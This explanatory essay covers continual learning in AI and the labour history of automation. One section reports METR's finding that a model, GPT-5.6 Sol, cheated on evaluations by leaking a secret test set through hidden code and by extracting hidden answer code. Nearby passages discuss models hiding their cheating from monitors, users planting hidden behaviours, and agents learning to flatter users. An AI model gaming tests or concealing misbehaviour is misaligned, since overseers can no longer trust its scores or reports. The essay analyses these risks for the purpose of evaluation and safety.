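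Other researchers have tried to give a network fast and slow memories. Titans, a Google design from 2024, combines a frozen main model with a small memory network that changes its weights during use when the input is surprising. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025) extends this idea to a series of layers that update at different speeds. One layer might change every few hundred words and another every few million, so brief episodes affect the fast layers while the slow ones keep what has proved useful for longer.

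Their model, Hope, has 1.3 billion weights and averaged about 57 percent on a set of standard language and reasoning tests. A conventional model of the same size averaged about 52 percent, and Titans came within half a point of Hope. These tests show that the design doesn't sacrifice ordinary ability, but not that it can keep learning for months. The extra memories also need computation while the model runs, and a provider would have to store a separate set for every user whose experience it wanted to keep apart.

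Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for each question it is given. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek et al., 2024) tested this on ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The program hid one pair at a time and trained the model to predict it from the others, and it also trained on rotated and reflected versions. A model with eight billion weights then solved 53 percent of a public set of puzzles, up to six times as many as without this step.

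Each puzzle had its own small adapter, which the program discarded afterwards. This avoided forgetting, but the model carried nothing over to the next puzzle and had to be trained again each time. *Continual Learning Exam* counts test-time training as a contribution to continual learning only when the system keeps the useful changes.

### A case from manufacturing

Some of the clearest practical uses of continual learning are in factories. Bosch, for example, makes parts by high-volume precision machining and wants to predict when its machines will need maintenance. When a new product configuration goes into production, the sensor readings change, and a model trained on earlier configurations has to learn the new pattern. It also has to remember the old patterns, because the earlier configurations remain in production. Keeping every old reading and retraining from scratch is often impractical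 because the machines produce too much data.

Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used five years of Bosch data on 25 configurations to compare continual learning with several alternatives, including ordinary retraining on the newest data, updating with each new observation, and using a separate model for every configuration. The study combined the predictions with robust optimisation, which looks for maintenance decisions that still work reasonably well when the predictions are somewhat wrong. Continual learning predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent relative to the alternatives.

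This is stronger evidence of practical value than a test on photographs, because the data came from a real production process and the study measured costs as well as accuracy. But the study compared methods on maintenance data, so the savings it found are not money saved on the factory floor. The task is also narrower than an office job, because the sensors are known and a breakdown shows fairly clearly that the prediction was wrong.

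In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026), including Feuerriegel, found a way to replay data that a factory has not kept. Training tends to leave traces of the most informative examples in a network's weights. Their method uses these traces to reconstruct approximate versions of old examples, which it mixes with the new data. They report large gains on public image collections and on two kinds of Bosch data. The reconstruction takes extra computation, and it could expose confidential training data.

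Continual learning has also begun to appear in industrial products. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announces a continual learning feature in MVTec's software, which customers use to inspect goods by camera. This is a product notice, not an independent test.

Self-driving cars are a more cautious case. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating the software that plans a car's route through traffic, uses data recorded after a planner has gone into service. Each update takes place offline, not in the cars as they drive, and produces a candidate for release. This is slower, but it lets developers test each version before it can hurt anyone.

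### What tests of learning over time show

The main general-purpose assistants still rely on notes. *Continual Learning Exam* describes Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as systems in which people designed the routines for storing memories and skills, while the agent has some choice over what to store. Its team tested eleven leading model variants in October 2026, all with frozen weights.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected it to take more than a few years. AI labs may have better methods they haven't released, but the public evidence so far fits Patel's forecast better.

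The exam has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another. An agent must pass each level before trying the next, and it can carry its notes forward. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of all levels and finished 23.3 percent of the tasks. Feedback and a second attempt raised the typical system's score by 5.3 percentage points.

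These scores are weaker evidence about learning than they seem. A system with no ability to learn and a fixed 75 percent chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46 percent of the levels and finish 24 percent of the tasks, which is almost exactly what the best system did. The best system may have learned a good deal while the levels got harder, or it may have learned nothing. Comparing its scores with those it gets after its notes are erased would help show which happened.

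*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) makes that comparison. Its test has 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, sometimes after a long gap and always with a new grid, so repeating a stored answer doesn't work. The system can submit an answer or ask for an example of the rule. Each wrong answer or example uses one point of a 16-point budget, and failing the puzzle uses all 16. A system that solves a puzzle after two examples and two wrong answers has used four points, or 25 percent of its budget.

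After the 200 puzzles, the researchers froze the system and tested it on new puzzles that used the same 25 rules, then on 100 puzzles with rules it had never met. They measured learning as

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

where U is the share of the budget that the system used, and U₀ is the share that it used with its memory erased before every puzzle. If a system used 40 percent of the budget without its memory and 20 percent with it, then S is 0.5, a saving of half.

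| What the system kept | Model | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples it had already paid for | Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 3% |
| Its own notes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 12% | 0% |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | GLM-5.3 Flash | 74% | 7% |
| Changes to its weights | Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 29% |

Notes could help a lot with familiar rules, but only if someone had told the system to write, check and save a program for each one. Without that instruction, it learned less than a system that only saved old examples. On new rules, no benefit from notes, examples or programs was distinguishable from zero. Only changing a model's weights made it clearly better at puzzles it hadn't seen.

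However, Qwen improved by imitating the replies of GLM, the more capable model, in situations that Qwen had reached, and GLM had read expert guidance that Qwen never saw. The researchers also tried methods that didn't depend on a stronger teacher, including reinforcement learning, but these didn't work. The result is good evidence that weights can hold general skills that notes fail to capture, at least in small models, but much weaker evidence that a system can acquire those skills by itself while it works.

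The system became better at unfamiliar rules when it served two or four people with different puzzles and updated its weights from all of them. This supports Cursor's practice of pooling its users' data, but a programmer who wants a model that learns only from her wouldn't get this benefit.

### A proposal for systems that run their own learning

In every method so far, people decide when and how the system learns, and from what data. Dupoux and colleagues want the system to make these decisions. Their starting point is how children switch between kinds of learning. A toddler with a new toy may shake it at random, watch another child play with it, follow a parent's instructions or stop to think.

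Their design has three parts. System A learns by observation, as a language model does when it predicts text. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens, as a child does when learning to walk. System A can predict the results of an action, so System B has less to try out, and System B can seek out situations where System A has more to learn. Developers already combine the two kinds of learning, but usually in an order fixed in advance, such as pretraining followed by reinforcement learning.

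System M would control the other two. It would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors, and use them to switch the system between observing, acting, planning and replaying stored experiences. For example, if a robot repeatedly failed to open a door, System M might have the robot watch someone else open it, then practise the movement in its own simulation.

System M is hard to build because it relies on signals from two systems that can't learn well without it. Dupoux and colleagues propose to copy evolution. A set of numbers, φ, would specify the starting state of all three systems, as genes do for an animal. Each simulated agent would live a whole life, with Systems A and B learning while System M stayed fixed. A score at the end of that life would guide changes to φ for the next generation. People would design only the score and the environments.

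This would take a huge amount of computation. A whole life provides only one data point for improving φ, so the process might need millions of lives, each with millions of learning steps. The simulations would have to run faster than real time and still be realistic enough for the lessons to carry over to the real world. The paper reports no experiment with the complete design, which it calls a tentative blueprint. It says that fully autonomous systems with a broad ability to learn are "probably decades away".

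That estimate is for a very demanding goal. A model that updated its weights every night from one office's work, without forgetting the previous month's, would fall far short of that goal but might still be very useful to the office. Building such a model may not require simulated evolution, since Bosch's predictions and Cursor's suggestions improved without it.

Dupoux and colleagues also warn that a system becomes harder to control as it gains more freedom to direct its own learning. An animal's internal rewards can lead it into addiction or self-harm, and an artificial system with similar signals might go wrong in comparable ways. They suggest that people should be able to audit System M and restrict what it does. Those checks would have to continue as long as the system kept learning, because a test before release covers only the version tested.

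## Would continual learning free AI systems from their creators' limits?

The best-known argument that it would comes from David Silver, one of AlphaZero's creators, and Richard Sutton. In 2025, Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

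1. Human data is running out. Developers have already used, or soon will, most of the high-quality material that could still improve a strong model.
2. Human data doesn't contain what nobody has discovered yet, such as new theorems and technologies.
3. Developers also train models on people's opinions of their answers. If those people undervalue a good idea, training steers the model away from it.
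4. An agent that acts and then learns from the measured results needs neither human examples nor human opinions of its plans.
5. As the agent improves, so does the experience it generates, and it can keep learning past the point where human knowledge stops.

The first step may be premature. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive told Patel that pretraining was still producing gains. The second step is right about knowledge that is missing from the data even in pieces, but a model can outperform each of its sources by combining what they knew separately. Silver and Sutton illustrate the limit with a historical example. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People had to run experiments to get beyond each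 way of thinking, because rereading existing work would not have been enough.

The third step matters most for continual learning, and adding numbers to the essay's cake example illustrates it. Suppose people who eat a miso caramel cake give it 8 out of 10 on average and give a plain one 6. Experts who only read the recipes expect 4 for the miso cake and 6 for the plain one, and each expert's score also varies at random by about 2 points. Averaging n scores shrinks the random part to about 2/√n, which is 0.2 for 100 scores and 0.02 for 10,000. The experts' shared 4-point error about the miso cake remains however many scores are averaged. A system that learned from their opinions for years would therefore keep predicting, with increasing confidence, that the plain cake is better.

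Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it comes from the measured result of an action. The tasters' scores are grounded even though they come from people, because the tasters report what happened when they ate the cake. Other grounded rewards could be exam results for a language tutor, or the tensile strength of a new material. Silver and Sutton also want agents to have long streams of experience. A health assistant, for example, would follow someone's sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice, whereas today's assistants mostly answer a question and start afresh.

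### A world too big to prepare for

In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton gave another reason for thinking that developers can't finish training a system before they release it, which he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. A designer can't make these adjustments in advance because she doesn't know which part that will be. For example, no training set could include how a particular robot's motors will wear, or what a particular investor will be thinking during a meeting with an AI assistant.

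Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, applies the idea to artificial training data. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, experts first have to work out what good practice data looks like. The interviewer objected that several self-driving car companies train their systems mainly in simulators, with good results. Javed replied that engineers build those simulators, notice where they differ from real roads and fix them. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

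Javed's reply also shows how much people can achieve without continual learning. A company that finds a fault in its simulator, repairs it and retrains the car is also learning from experience, with engineers doing the slow parts. The hypothesis is a good reason to think that somebody has to keep updating the system. Whether the system should update itself without engineers depends on how many different situations it meets and how quickly they change. A car company can afford engineers for one kind of vehicle, but nobody will hire a team to retrain an assistant for each small dental practice.

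Sutton doesn't claim to have such a system yet. In a June 2025 lecture, reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he said most existing algorithms still could not learn continually and that superintelligent agents would take several decades. In the 2026 interview, he described Oak Lab's goal as within reach.

### Do AI systems need to learn on the job?

In a June 2025 post, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", as Transformer reports. He had tried to build tools that used language models to pick the best clips from a transcript. The models did the job fairly well, but he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee, so he kept hiring people. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) compares a model that relies on notes to a line of students who each try the saxophone once and then write advice for the next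 student, who still can't play however good the advice becomes.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees that the problem is a major obstacle. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects progress from 2026 to depend on research again. He imagines a future superintelligence as a "superintelligent 15-year-old" (quoted by saanyaojha in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*). It would start with a great capacity to learn but still have most of its learning ahead of it.

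Amodei is less worried, and said in August 2025 that continual learning might turn out to be easier than it seems. In February 2026 he told Patel that a model's broad training, together with in-context learning, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. A model can take in a million tokens at once, which a person would need days or weeks to read, and Amodei considers this a somewhat weaker and shorter form of learning on the job. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning itself within a year or two.

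Amodei's main evidence was programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves, and he said customers rarely complain that the model lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel reasonably replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is already a written memory of the work. A new programmer may need six months to understand a large program, while a model can read it in minutes. But nobody has written down how a particular hospital ward copes on a bad night. Amodei's example shows that reading can replace experience where a good record exists, and it provides little evidence about jobs without one.

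Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further than Amodei. He thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free", as quoted in Transformer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models would transform the world even without continual learning. That could be true even if Patel is right that such models can't take over whole jobs, since a technology can change an economy by taking over parts of many jobs.

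In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel considered whether an employee's first six months could fit into a model's input. One difficulty is memory. The model Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for each token it reads, so a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, roughly 35 million times less. Newer designs compress what a model stores as it reads. But Patel thinks a system needs to condense its experience to draw general lessons from it, as people do when they forget the details of a working day and remember what it taught them.

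Moving the lessons into the weights is difficult because ordinary training needs far more examples than one user provides. Patel's preferred remedy is on-policy self-distillation, which runs the same model with and without the record of a long working session in its input. The version without the record attempts a task, and training moves its prediction for each word towards what the version with the record would have predicted. This gives much more information than a single reward at the end, and no outside judge has to score the work. But if the model drew a wrong lesson from the session, the method would put that lesson into the weights too.

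Patel then describes a scenario for the end of 2027, without giving it a probability. A model works alongside someone for a week, and if the person gives it a thumbs up, it absorbs what it learned. A year before describing this, he had not expected a solution within the next few years. The end of 2027 also falls within the period Amodei named, so the two now differ less about when continual learning might arrive than about how much depends on it.

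### Systems that stopped learning and still beat their makers

A system can outperform the people who built it without continual learning. Chinook never learned its weights, and AlphaZero finished training before its match against Stockfish. AlphaZero's rewards were grounded, but it received all of them before anyone used the program.

Silver and Sutton make two separate recommendations, to take rewards from results and to continue learning during use. Taking rewards from results removes the limit set by human opinion, and developers can do it before release wherever they have a game, a proof checker or a good simulator. Learning during use helps with things that only come up then, such as how one patient responds to a drug. It may not require changing the system's weights, since Silver and Sutton count in-context learning as a way for an agent to adapt. In the Continual-ARC tests, though,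 only changes to the weights clearly helped with unfamiliar rules.

Sutton has also argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. But the evaluation can come from outside the model. In AlphaEvolve, an automatic test scored the suggestions of frozen language models. Both that arrangement and a system that never stops learning need a trustworthy test.

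### When the reward or the test is wrong

A continual learner gets better at whatever earns reward. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a practical example in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

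METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed parts of a secret test set. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The measured time horizon depends mostly on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
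|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Leaving the attempts out widens the uncertainty because it removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

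Suppose a system learns continually from a test like this, where honest attempts pass 40 percent of the time and a trick that nobody has noticed passes 90 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning will make the trick more likely after every round. The score more than doubles, but the system has learned nothing that would help a customer. METR could correct its figures because people read the attempts and decided which to count. A system that ran its own training would need someone or something to make the same decision before each update.

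Penalising the cheating that people detect doesn't reliably stop a system from cheating, because the system can also avoid the penalty by hiding its cheating better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly. It also praised OpenAI for not training the model on what it writes while reasoning, since such training could teach it to conceal its intentions. METR might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

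Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems taken from real software projects, and found tests with this flaw. For example, a test might require an exact error message that the problem never mentions. If a tenth of the problems had tests like that, a perfect programmer who worked only from the problem descriptions would score about 90 percent. A higher score would suggest luck or some knowledge of the expected answers. A system trained on those problems would earn extra reward for remembering or guessing what the test's author expected, so the author's oversight would become part of what it learned.

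Users' feedback can be malicious as well as mistaken. Patel warns that if a model combines what it learns from all its users, some of them could plant hidden behaviours in it. He knows of little research on keeping a model trustworthy while its weights keep changing, since most work on AI safety assumes the weights are fixed.

### Practice that nobody can repeat

Silver and Sutton point out that the world is full of signals that could serve as rewards, from profits and crop yields to carbon dioxide levels. Patel thinks a signal is of limited use unless a system can also easily practise the task many times. His example is operating ordinary websites and applications, which language models have learned more slowly than programming. The result of an online purchase is easy to check, because the right item either arrives or doesn't. But Amazon would soon block a thousand copies of a model that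 all tried to make the same purchase, whereas a developer can give a thousand copies the same programming problem, each with its own identical copy of the software.

Patel acknowledges other causes, such as the smaller amount of visual material in pretraining. The slowness is also relative. Amodei said in February that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months. Developers can build imitations of popular applications for models to practise on, and models that program well may soon build them cheaply. So Patel expects this particular problem to go away.

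He doesn't expect the same of building a company, winning an election or arguing a court case. A thousand parallel attempts at a ten-minute programming problem give a model almost seven days of practice in ten minutes. A founder may wait five years to learn whether her company succeeded, and she can't try again with just one decision changed. Even when the result is clear, she can learn little from it about which of her thousands of decisions mattered. People still manage to learn something from so little evidence, but models trained with current methods mostly don't.

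The system might get around this by building its own simulation of the situation and practising there, which Patel calls dreaming. A program named EfficientZero did this with Atari video games. It played dozens of imagined steps for each real one, and Patel thinks it would probably beat a human beginner after two hours on an unfamiliar game. But Atari games are small and regular. A simulated market will be wrong in places, and a system that practises in it long enough may learn strategies that work only because of the errors. It would have to test its strategies in the real market to find out, which would still be slow.

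Silver and Sutton accept that some experience takes time to gain. A drug designed with AI still needs trials in people, and they suggest that delays like this may naturally limit how fast AI could improve itself. The same delays limit how soon a system could surpass human experts in medicine or politics by learning from results. Until the results come in, developers can only train it on someone's opinion of what will probably work.

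### Who checks the work?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) analyzes that problem by comparing the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of doing the task falls as computing gets cheaper and data accumulates, while the cost of verification depends on human time and how long mistakes take to show. Combining the two costs gives four kinds of work. The examples here are only illustrations.

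| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone", e.g. a short piece of code with good tests | "Runaway Risk Zone", e.g. a thirty-year maintenance plan for a bridge |
| Hard to automate | "Human Artisan Zone", e.g. a haircut | "Pure Tacit Zone", e.g. bringing up a child |

They think early AI products succeeded in chat, images and short pieces of code because people can judge those in seconds. As agents take on longer and more important tasks, checking their work becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a law firm's lawyers can check 20 contracts a day and its AI agents draft 200. If 5 percent of the drafts have serious errors, about nine of the 180 unchecked contracts are faulty. Faster agents wouldn't increase the number of checked contracts, but the firm might still send out the unchecked ones because it collects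 the fees now and the disputes come years later.

The supply of checkers may also shrink. Junior lawyers learn to spot a bad clause by drafting routine contracts, the work the agents take over first. Senior lawyers, meanwhile, can profit from turning their expertise into training data. One AI system could check another's work, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots, as language models often do.

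Their model is theoretical, and its more alarming conclusions depend on verification staying expensive. It won't in some fields, such as mathematics, where Lean can check formal proofs. Sampling can also save a lot of effort. The lawyers could estimate a 5 percent error rate to within about two percentage points by reading 400 contracts chosen at random from 10,000. But a sample that size would probably miss a single contract that could ruin a client, and sampling doesn't help if the person checking can't recognise mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect that better monitoring tools and faster training for experts will help.

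Continual learning makes sampling harder, because a sample taken last month comes from a system that has since changed. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead of a single check before release. That would suit a system that changes slowly, but one that updated every night could go through about ninety versions between quarterly inspections.

### A reward that users can correct

Silver and Sutton anticipated the question of who would choose the rewards. They propose a reward that draws on measured results but changes with the user's goals and reactions. In its simplest form it might be a weighted sum,

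r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is a signal from the world and each w determines how much that signal counts. In the essay, a neural network would work out how to combine the signals, and it could do so in more complicated ways. The agent learns on two levels. On the lower one, it looks for actions that increase r. On the upper one, feedback from the user adjusts the combination so that a higher r goes with a more satisfied user.

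For someone who asks to get fitter, the signals might be her resting heart rate, hours of sleep and daily steps. If steps count for too much, the agent may urge her to go for a walk at midnight. When she complains, the reward shifts towards sleep. A little human feedback could therefore guide a lot of automatic learning, which would help if human attention is scarce. This also avoids the problem with the cake experts, because the user only has to notice whether she feels better and doesn't have to understand or approve of a plan beforehand.

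Learning from user feedback works less well when the user can't judge the result either. Someone with a badly drafted contract may be satisfied until a dispute begins, years after they would have given the thumbs up in Patel's scenario for 2027. An agent that learns from satisfaction may also start to flatter and reassure users, because that can raise satisfaction more easily than good work does. Feedback meant to correct the agent would then reward the flattery and make the problem worse.

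Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward step by step. In the standard example of a system told to make as many paperclips as possible, they say that signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Such correction requires the damage to be visible early and reversible, unlike the damage in Wiener's bottle factory. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that systems that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to understand.

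People would also still have to decide whose reactions count. If a landlord's agent finds a way to raise the rents, the landlord will report that he is satisfied, but his tenants won't. Silver and Sutton mention indications of human concern in general, but they don't say how the system should weigh the tenants' complaints against the landlord's approval. Whoever designs the reward has to settle that, and the agent can't learn from later experience whether they chose well, because it will measure success by that choice.

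## Why did earlier automation leave so much work for people?

History offers another reassurance about AI. Machines have taken over a huge amount of work in the past two centuries, and most adults still have jobs. The largest example is farming in the United States. According to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026), about 41 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 2 percent in 2000. Yet the economist David Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, notes that the share of Americans in paid work rose over the century, even as women moved from the home into the labour market.

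Farming's share of the workforce fell slowly, by about half a percentage point a year between 1900 and 1970, so much of the adjustment could happen between generations. A farmer could keep farming while his children took jobs in town. In Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI*, the economist Erik Hurst adds that farm workers could move into manufacturing because the skills gap was fairly small and the timing was favourable.

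### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists often use bank tellers to argue that a machine can take over much of a job without reducing the number of people who do it. Autor, drawing on research by James Bessen, reports that the number of cash machines in the United States grew from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. The workforce as a whole grew faster, so tellers became a smaller part of it.

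Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, which encouraged banks to open more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third, but the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. If the changes had been exactly a third and 40 percent, urban branches would have needed about 93 percent as many tellers as before (0.67 × 1.4), so new branches made up for most of the loss. Cash machines were not the only cause of the growth, because deregulation also let banks open more branches. Tellers' work changed too, as they spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

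By the time Autor published this account, teller jobs were already disappearing. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, by the blogger David Oks (2026), reports that the number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts tellers differently and its figures are higher, but they also show a steep fall. The bureau's *In the money* projected a loss of 41,800 teller jobs, or 8.3 percent, between 2016 and 2026, which implies that there were about 504,000 in 2016. Its *Tellers* gives 339,200 for 2025. The occupation therefore lost about 165,000 jobs in nine years, nearly four times the loss the bureau had projected for ten. The bureau now projects a further 13 percent decline by 2035.

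Oks blames the smartphone. Cash machines did some of a branch's work, but banking apps give customers little reason to visit a branch at all. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent.

He is probably right that mobile banking caused most of the decline, but cash machines also reduced the need for tellers. By his own figures, they helped reduce the number of tellers in the average branch from 21 to about 13. New branches offset this reduction for decades, until banks began to close branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects more capable cash machines, which can issue debit cards or detect counterfeit notes, to reduce the demand for tellers further.

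The history of bank tellers up to 2010 supports the reassurance that automation leaves work for people, but extending it to 2025 removes that support. We can't tell from either account what happened to individual tellers, since a former teller may now have a better job elsewhere in the bank or no job at all.

### Workers who lost for decades

British handloom weavers first gained from automation and then lost badly. Machines made their raw material, spun cotton, cheaper (MIT Stone Center, 2026). The power loom then took over weaving itself. The purchasing power of handloom weavers' wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

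Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) note in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that cotton became one of the largest sectors of the British economy, yet real wages for cotton weavers did not rise for decades. The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He changed his mind after seeing what happened to the weavers.

Hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed in a trade that paid less and less, more because there was little other work worth learning than because they couldn't learn it. Diplomatic Courier, a magazine on world affairs, explains that the new mills needed few workers, and that many weavers disliked the harsh conditions and the loss of independence. Britain also created few other well-paid jobs until the railways expanded in the 1830s.

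American manufacturing is a more recent case. Hurst says that about two million men dropped out of the workforce over the past 25 years as the sector changed. This happened gradually, outside recessions, and no neighbouring industry could hire them. Automation was only one cause, along with companies moving production abroad and rising imports. But the men's experience shows that an economy can keep growing while many people who lose their jobs never return to work.

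### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists explain these different outcomes by looking at tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, each of which firms can give to people or machines. When machines take over tasks that people did, demand for labour falls, which is called the displacement effect. But automation also makes production cheaper, which raises output and income and so increases demand for the tasks people still do. This is the productivity effect, and the early weavers benefited from it when yarn became cheap.

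The size of the productivity effect depends partly on how much more customers buy. If each worker produces twice as much, an industry needs the same number of workers only if it sells twice as much. Food sales didn't grow as fast as output per farm worker, because people can eat only so much. Families spent a smaller share of their income on food and bought other things. Autor gives a similar example from the 1920s, when cars put stable hands and blacksmiths out of work while roadside motels and fast-food restaurants grew to serve drivers.

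People could have responded to higher productivity by working far less. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. People took longer holidays and retired earlier, but mostly they chose to earn and spend more, which kept up the demand for labour.

Demand for labour also rises when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, which is called the reinstatement effect. For example, somebody had to repair the cars that replaced horses. The effect depends on being better than machines at something. American farms in the early twentieth century also used 22 million work animals, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*. Tractors replaced them too, and no new industry needed that many horses and mules.

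Displacement and reinstatement both change the labour share, the part of total income paid to workers. Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on ten tasks, with people doing six and machines doing four. The labour share is 60 percent. When machines take over a fifth task, it falls to 50 percent. Then a new task appears that people do better than machines, and it receives a tenth of all spending. The ten older tasks share the remaining 90 percent, and people earn half of that. The labour share rises to 45 + 10 = 55 percent.

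A smaller share of a larger output may still be worth more, so the labour share alone doesn't determine wages. Total pay equals the labour share times total output. Dividing both by the number of workers gives

average wage = labour share × output per worker

If each worker produces $100,000 a year and the labour share is 60 percent, the average wage is $60,000. If automation then cuts the share to 50 percent, output per worker has to grow by 20 percent, to $120,000, to keep the average wage at $60,000, and by more than that for wages to rise. If new tasks bring the share back to 55 percent, output per worker has to grow by only about 9 percent (60/55 − 1) to keep the average wage at $60,000.

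| Growth in output per worker | Average wage if the labour share is 50% | Average wage if new tasks raise it to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| 5% | $52,500 | $57,750 |
| 10% | $55,000 | $60,500 |
| 20% | $60,000 | $66,000 |
| 30% | $65,000 | $71,500 |

A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for wages than an excellent one. If a self-service checkout is only slightly cheaper than a cashier, it displaces the cashier and adds almost nothing to output. Economists call machines like this "so-so technologies". A machine that did the same task at a tenth of the cost would also displace the cashier, but it would leave customers with more money to spend on things other people make.

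The formula is true by definition, so it can't predict how much output will grow or whether new tasks will appear. It also covers only people who still have jobs. Suppose the economy has 100 workers, who produce $10 million and receive $6 million. Automation raises output to $11 million, the labour share falls to 50 percent, and ten workers lose their jobs. The average wage rises from $60,000 to about $61,100, even though workers' total pay falls to $5.5 million.

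Using American industry data, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that employment grew more slowly over the three decades to the late 2010s because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly than before. This suggests that the balance had begun to shift against workers well before language models existed. However, they inferred these effects from changes across whole industries, because nobody has a complete record of which tasks machines took over and which were new. Other changes, such as firms gaining more power to set prices, can also lower an industry's labour share.

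### Tasks that nobody could write down

The task model explains what happens when machines take over some tasks and not others, but not which tasks they will take over. For a long time, computers took over only tasks whose rules programmers could state. Autor calls this limit Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell".

People kept doing these tasks even as computing became far cheaper. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the cost of a standard set of calculations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, with most of the decline since 1980. A bank could therefore automate its payroll for almost nothing, but it still needed people to talk with worried customers.

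In 2003, Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used this distinction to explain how computers change work. They called a task routine if people could write down all its steps, even if it took skill. Bookkeeping calculations, filing and repetitive assembly are examples. They found that computers replaced people in routine tasks and complemented them in tasks that called for problem-solving, intuition or persuasion. A lawyer with a searchable database of cases, for example, spends less time finding precedents and more time deciding how to use them. Computers had little direct effect on cleaning a hotel room or serving a meal, which require physical adaptability but not much information.

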